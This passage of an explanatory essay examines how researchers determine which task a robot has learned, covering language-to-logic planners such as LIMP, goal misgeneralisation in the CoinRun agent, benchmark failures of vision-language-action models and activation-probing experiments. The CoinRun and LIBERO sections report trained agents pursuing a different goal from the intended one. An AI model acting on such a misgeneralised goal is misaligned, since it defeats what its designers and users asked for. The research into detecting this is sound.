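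Only some robots that learn from people identify a task in this way. *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026) distinguishes between methods that extract the task from a human video and those that transfer the person's actions or only make the images look more like what a robot would see. *SparTa* (Röfer, Heppert and Valada, 2026) uses the first approach. It estimates from several demonstrations how the relations between objects should change, and leaves the robot to find its own movements. *LATMOS* (2025) aims to learn a model that can also check whether a new sequence of observations completes the task. Such a model would be a learned version of PLANEX's completion check, and would repeat any mistake the robot made in identifying the task.

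### Instructions that a person can inspect

Most of the shepherd's difficulty would disappear if she could say "leave the lame one". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a user who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A demonstration would show a path that curves around the laptop, but from the sentence the robot can also learn that the laptop is the reason for the curve. The system uses such corrections to edit the features in the robot's representation of the task. In Bobu and colleagues' example, a correction could add the missing feature, distance from the table, if the user knows to mention it.

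People leave a lot out of their instructions. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, point out that someone asked to fetch an object will move quietly past a sleeping baby without being told. A robot needs that expectation made explicit, so someone has to notice which expectations it is missing, preferably before it moves.

*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026) contrasts a system that turns an instruction into a formal goal for a planner with one that keeps updating its commands as the user interjects. The second system is more flexible, but the first gives the user an explicit specification to check.

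Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes a system of the first kind called LIMP. One of its instructions is to bring a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it while watching out for a robot in front of the toy. A language model translates this into *temporal logic*, which can express order and prohibitions. A simplified version is

F(pick(toy) ∧ F(near(whiteboard) ∧ release(toy))) ∧ (¬near(robot) U release(toy))

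F means "at some point" and U means "until". The robot must pick up the toy and later release it near the whiteboard, and until then it must stay away from the other robot. LIMP shows the user the objects it has extracted and an English version of the steps, and the user can correct them before planning starts. Vision models then find every toy, whiteboard and robot in images from an earlier tour of the building, and geometric tests keep the ones that fit the description. Finally, a planner computes a route, treating the forbidden area as an obstacle.

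Quartey tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, without any correction by users. He compared it with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model chooses the steps, and Code as Policies, in which it writes a program. The table gives the share of plans that met all the requirements of the instruction:

| Type of instruction | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
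| Detailed descriptions of objects (24) | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex wording (25) | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple wording (25) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complicated order (37) | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Complicated order and spatial descriptions (39) | 79% | 38% | 38% |

The formal specification helped most when the instruction contained strict requirements. LIMP did worse than NLMap-SayCan on complex wording, which included requests such as putting "something I would like" on the sofa for a person who likes fruit. The user doesn't name the object in that request, and LIMP's translation isn't designed to infer it. All three systems used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the differences between them are more informative than the percentages, which might well be higher with a current language model.

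Quartey stresses that a correct plan can still carry out the wrong task, because the planner guarantees only that the plan satisfies the specification. For example, LIMP interprets "in front of" relative to the origin of its map, so a user on the other side of the room might mean a different whiteboard from the one LIMP chooses. The user could notice the mistake in LIMP's three-dimensional display but could not correct it there.

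Other systems let the user check more than a formula. With *SHRIMP* (2026), users revise a plan in ordinary language and watch it in simulation before the robot carries it out. In a study with 35 participants, this improved their sense of control and made the robot more transparent to them. These results are weaker evidence than a count of how often the robot ended up with the right task. *Distill* (2026) asks users for a description of the task and a list of steps, and notes that people tend to over-specify such lists. A shepherd who wrote "speed up, then turn left at the oak" would specify the robot's movements precisely but not which sheep to leave behind.

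An explicit specification would let her find the mistake before she lost a sheep. She could read "all the sheep in the pen", change it to "all except the lame one", and notice that the specification doesn't yet include going back for that one later. But she can learn what the robot will try to do from the specification only if it controls the robot's behaviour. LIMP's planner derives every action from the formula, whereas a trained robot may not follow even a clear instruction.

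## Trained robots: testing whether the instructed task was learned

To train a robot's neural network, the designer supplies examples or rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights. Because no programmer connects the instruction to the robot's movements by hand, the designer then has to find out which task the robot learned.

### How training selects a policy

Training can start from examples. A person steers the robot through a job many times, and a computer stores each situation s with the action a that the person chose. The algorithm then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average difference between the network's actions and the person's:

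error(θ) = average of ‖π_θ(s) − a‖²

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions itself, and the algorithm makes those that led to more reward more likely. Either way, the algorithm compares policies only in situations that come up during training.

Suppose a tin of soup stands at the same point on the table in every demonstration, and the instruction is always "put the soup in the basket". One policy finds the object named in the instruction, another finds any tin, and a third reaches for that point on the table. All three choose the same actions in these demonstrations, so they have the same training error. Training could produce any of them, depending on the network's design, its initial weights and which rule is easiest to learn. Testing the robot with the tin in its usual place can't show which policy it learned, just as 1,000 trials with the lamp at the east wall couldn't show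 whether that robot was seeking the lamp.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in trained agents. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, while the rest of the level varied. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

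Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, the agent gets little of the intended reward because it acts capably but as if pursuing a different reward. In a *capability* failure, the agent gets stuck or dies instead. A low score alone isn't enough to tell the two failures apart.

The researchers also proposed a way to tell the two apart from the agent's path. They compared how probable the path would be if the agent were heading for some particular square of a small grid with how probable it would be under an arbitrary rule with no goal. For an agent that went to the goal's old position, the path was about eight million times more probable under the first assumption. For one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the path was slightly more probable under the second. Like MacDermott and colleagues' measure, this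 criterion needs no access to the agent's internals.

Counting coins can also misleadingly suggest partial success, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

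More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. There is no general rule for how much variation is enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

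The CoinRun agent hadn't learned to pursue the coin, but it might have learned either to move right or to reach the end wall. To test which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the idea that it had learned to move right.

The agent also had a *critic*, a part that estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall and didn't change noticeably when a coin was visible. Someone inferring the agent's task from these estimates would conclude that it was to reach the wall. But the estimates fail the condition of use, because the critic doesn't choose the moves.

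In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was compatible with seeking either the colour or the shape, so this was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour.

### Robots that take written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe such models as connecting visual and linguistic knowledge to a robot's actions. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. In principle, the user can give the robot a new task by typing a new sentence, much as Shakey's users could write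 a new goal.

The VLA π0.5 combines a vision-language model of about three billion parameters with a smaller network, the *action expert*, that produces the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, explain how such an expert learns. The training algorithm mixes a demonstrated movement x₁ with random noise x₀ in a proportion t:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

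The expert receives this mixture, along with information o from the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. Its error is

‖v(x_t, t, o) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

where v is the prediction. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and turns it into a movement in several steps. The error measures how closely the network reproduces demonstrated movements, and has no term for whether the soup ended up in the basket.

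Researchers commonly test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm whose four main groups are Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Many models succeed in over 90% of runs, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for changes in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see.

### Changing the objects, positions and instructions

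Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task it asks for, and the visual surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 runs per task. Scores above 90% on LIBERO fell to as low as 0.0%, with the sharpest falls when object positions or the task changed. The best result they highlight under changed positions was 38%, by π0.5 on the Goal tasks, where the other two models scored zero.

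The individual failures are more informative. Researchers put alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stood and told a robot to put the dressing in the basket, but it picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot. It also moved the dressing when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". These examples don't show how often such failures happen, but they suggest that the robot had learned to make a particular movement in a particular scene.

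Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of alteration. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for four models and four of these alterations:

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 82 | 77 |
| π0 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 61 | 70 |
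| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 72 | 34 |
| OpenVLA | 77 | 1 | 4 | 27 | 32 |

The low scores with a moved camera don't show that the robots had learned the wrong task. A robot that was aiming for the right object but misjudged its position would also fail.

The fairly high scores for reworded instructions are ambiguous in the opposite way, because a robot will succeed if it understands both wordings, but also if it would have done the same thing without any instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object tasks. They then changed the target, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene, and changed the success criterion to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the robots could still pick something up and put it in the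 basket.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore language, but this is too general. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared scenes that give the task away with scenes that could go with several tasks. In this table, success always means completing the *original* task:

| Model and tasks | Correct instruction | No instruction | Wrong object named |
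|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 100% | 96% | Not reported |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 98% | 12% | Not reported |
| X-VLA, Object | 100% | 60% | 60–90% |
| X-VLA, Goal | 94% | 10% | 4–10% |
| GR00T N1.5, Object | 93% | 70% | 50% |
| GR00T N1.5, Goal | 97% | 0% | 0% |

On the Object tasks, the scene usually shows the robot which task to do, so it has little need for the instruction during training. The Goal scenes don't show this, and the instruction makes a large difference there. OpenVLA-OFT's 12% conflicts with Fei and colleagues' report that a blank instruction substantially reduced its success only on the Long tasks. Grant and colleagues' result is easier to explain, because without an instruction the robot can't tell which of several tasks the user wants.

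Even when an instruction affects what a robot does, the robot may not respond to its meaning. Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

### What changed in 2026

Newer models do much better on some of these tests. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) introduces a model, VPP2, and compares it with published results for π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO:

| Alteration and model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
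|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different task requested, π0.5 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Different task requested, VPP2 | 58% | 47% | 55% | 31% |
| Positions swapped, π0.5 | 20% | 17% | 38% | 8% |
| Positions swapped, VPP2 | 54% | 58% | 37% | 20% |

VPP2 still fails in more than half of the runs overall, but a robot that only repeated the movement it had learned for each scene could not reach a success rate of about 50% on the newly requested task. On the Object tasks with swapped positions, *RageVLA* (2026) reports success rates of 94% and 96.5% in two evaluations of the same model. These rates are close to the model's score on the original tasks, so training on demonstrations does not inevitably make a robot rely on fixed positions.

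Scores on LIBERO-Plus have also risen. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites an average of 85.7% for π0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, including 91.2% with reworded instructions. These figures say little about whether the robots learned the instructed task, because LIBERO-Plus changes the wording of instructions but keeps the task the same. When researchers asked π0.5 for a different task, it succeeded in only 1 or 2% of runs. (The scores come from different research groups, which may have trained the model differently.)

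Varied training has the same limitation. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, which raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with a moved camera rose by 37 percentage points, but its score with reworded instructions rose by only about five. To teach a robot to follow instructions, the training also has to pair the same scene with instructions that require different actions, which is the equivalent of moving the coin.

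Success still depends heavily on which alteration is used. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 22 fixed alterations to the Goal tasks. X-VLA succeeded in every run under one of them and in none under several others. Under three alterations, five models failed every run.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) studies failures of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-PRO. Its title suggests an explanation that fits most of these results: the robot uses the instruction to select a movement from training and repeats it. Such a robot would need the instruction in the Goal scenes and would still fail when asked for something new. People also watched videos of the runs and labeled what the robot did, which is useful because a success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that did the old task from one that dropped the right object.

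### Decoding the instruction

Researchers can also look for the task in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They record the activations under different instructions and fit a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, that predicts the instruction from the activations. In late layers of the five VLAs that Grant and colleagues tested, probes identified the category of instruction with over 99% accuracy, even though the robots' behaviour often hardly depended on the instruction.

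A toy network shows how this can happen. Let v be the activations it computes from the image and t those it computes from the instruction, and let

action = Av + Bt

where A and B are weights. If B is zero, a probe can read the instruction perfectly from t, but changing t will never change the action. Training can leave B at zero if the image alone is always enough to predict the demonstrated action. The instruction is one of the network's inputs, so it isn't surprising that traces of it remain in the activations.

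The size of a change in activations can also be misleading. When Wulff and Cangelosi swapped direction words in the instructions, such as "left" and "right", the overall pattern of activations in GR00T N1.7's action network changed comparatively little. But these swaps had some of the largest effects on predicted movement of any change they tried.

### Altering the activations

To test whether VLAs use their internal states, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, altered individual neurons. Some layers of a VLA compute a sum

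output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_m w_m

where fᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed vector. The researchers interpreted each vector by finding the words that it would make most probable if the network were producing text. They then chose groups of neurons linked with words such as "fast" or "slow", and replaced their activations with a constant.

In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved about 28% further on average when the "fast" neurons were activated than when the "slow" ones were. On a real arm, activating the "low" and "slow" neurons produced the lowest paths and the slowest movements, and had more effect than adding these words to the instruction. Activating the "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect, as did activating random neurons. Häon and colleagues suggest that the robot's normal movements may already have counted as high and fast.

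This is evidence of use, but speed and height only describe *how* a robot moves. A robot can move slowly whether or not it is carrying the right toy to the right basket. To find a task representation, researchers have to show that altering a state changes which result the robot brings about.

Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them while the robot faced another. In simulation, excluding cases too close to call, the robot's movements matched the recorded task rather than the current one 99.6% of the time. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm, π0.5 carried out the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction (blocks to toy) and in 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the insertion, and did so once in 48 runs with random changes of the same size.

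The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs, sometimes closing its gripper on nothing. They conclude that the robot had learned movements tied to fixed points in space, and that this explains its failures on tests like LIBERO-PRO.

The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The researchers inserted the activations into two layers near the end of an 18-layer network throughout the run. Those layers may represent little more than the robot's next movement. If so, replaying their activations would send even a robot that could find objects very well to the old position. Without the insertion, the real arm went to the object's new position, which suggests that the network's earlier layers used the camera image to determine where the arm should go.

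Another of their results is better evidence of a task representation. They gave the robots no instruction and instead altered the activations in the vision-language part, at the positions where the instruction would normally be. In four of the five VLAs, this restored the robot's choice of the right goal, while random alterations and alterations for a different task did not. The fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate vision-language part and didn't respond. So in the other four, some internal state helps determine which task the robot does. It would be useful to repeat this with the object in a new place. A state that stands for "soup in the basket" should send the arm to wherever the soup is, whereas one that merely selects a movement from training would send it to the soup's old position.

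### Four combinations of evidence

Suppose researchers test both a robot's internal states and its performance. Internal evidence is *present* if they find a state that encodes the instructed task and can switch the robot to a different task by altering that state. Performance is *right* if the robot follows a changed instruction, including when the objects have moved.

| Internal evidence | Performance | Representation-based account | Performance-based account |
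|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Right | The robot learned the task | The robot learned the task |
| Absent | Wrong | There is no sign that it learned the task | It did not learn the task, but may have learned another |
| Present | Wrong | It may have learned the task but be unable to carry it out | It did not learn the task, but may have learned another |
| Absent | Right | It does the task without representing it, or the researchers missed the state | The robot learned the task |

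When a robot internally represents the instructed task and performs it correctly, the accounts agree about what its task is, though for different reasons. Results like VPP2's show only the correct performance, and only for the instructions and scenes tested.

On both accounts, the CoinRun agent did not learn to collect the coin. On the performance-based account, its task was to move right, because that description predicted what it would do at the permeable wall. On the representation-based account, moving right was its task only if it also had an internal state that represented being further right and guided its moves.

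A robot may encode "tomato sauce in the basket" and use that state to choose its movements, but mistake the soup for the sauce. On the representation-based account, the robot has the right task but carries it out incorrectly, and an engineer should improve its vision. A defender of the performance-based account can say the same if the robot succeeds once the labels are easier to read. But if the robot takes the soup in every condition tested, that account gives no grounds for saying its task involves the sauce.

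π0.5 shows that the answer can depend on which instructions one tests. In the Goal scenes it usually does the right task when given an instruction from training, and altering its internal state can restore that choice. When the instruction asks for something new, it almost always fails. Its internal state may therefore represent the trained tasks, or only select the movements that go with them. Neither reading would show that it represents the new task.

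The puck robots could build a pile without any internal state that represented one, but they always did the same job. If a robot responds correctly to different instructions in the same scene, some internal difference between those instructions must affect its movements. The robot could still lack a state that represents the result, for example if it only linked each instruction to a separate set of reactions. This becomes less likely as the robot correctly follows more new instructions.

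The researchers may also have missed a state that exists. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, removing a single feature of the activations had no effect in 28 to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, probably because the networks spread the same information over several features. An engineer who removes one feature at a time and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the robot has no representation of its task.
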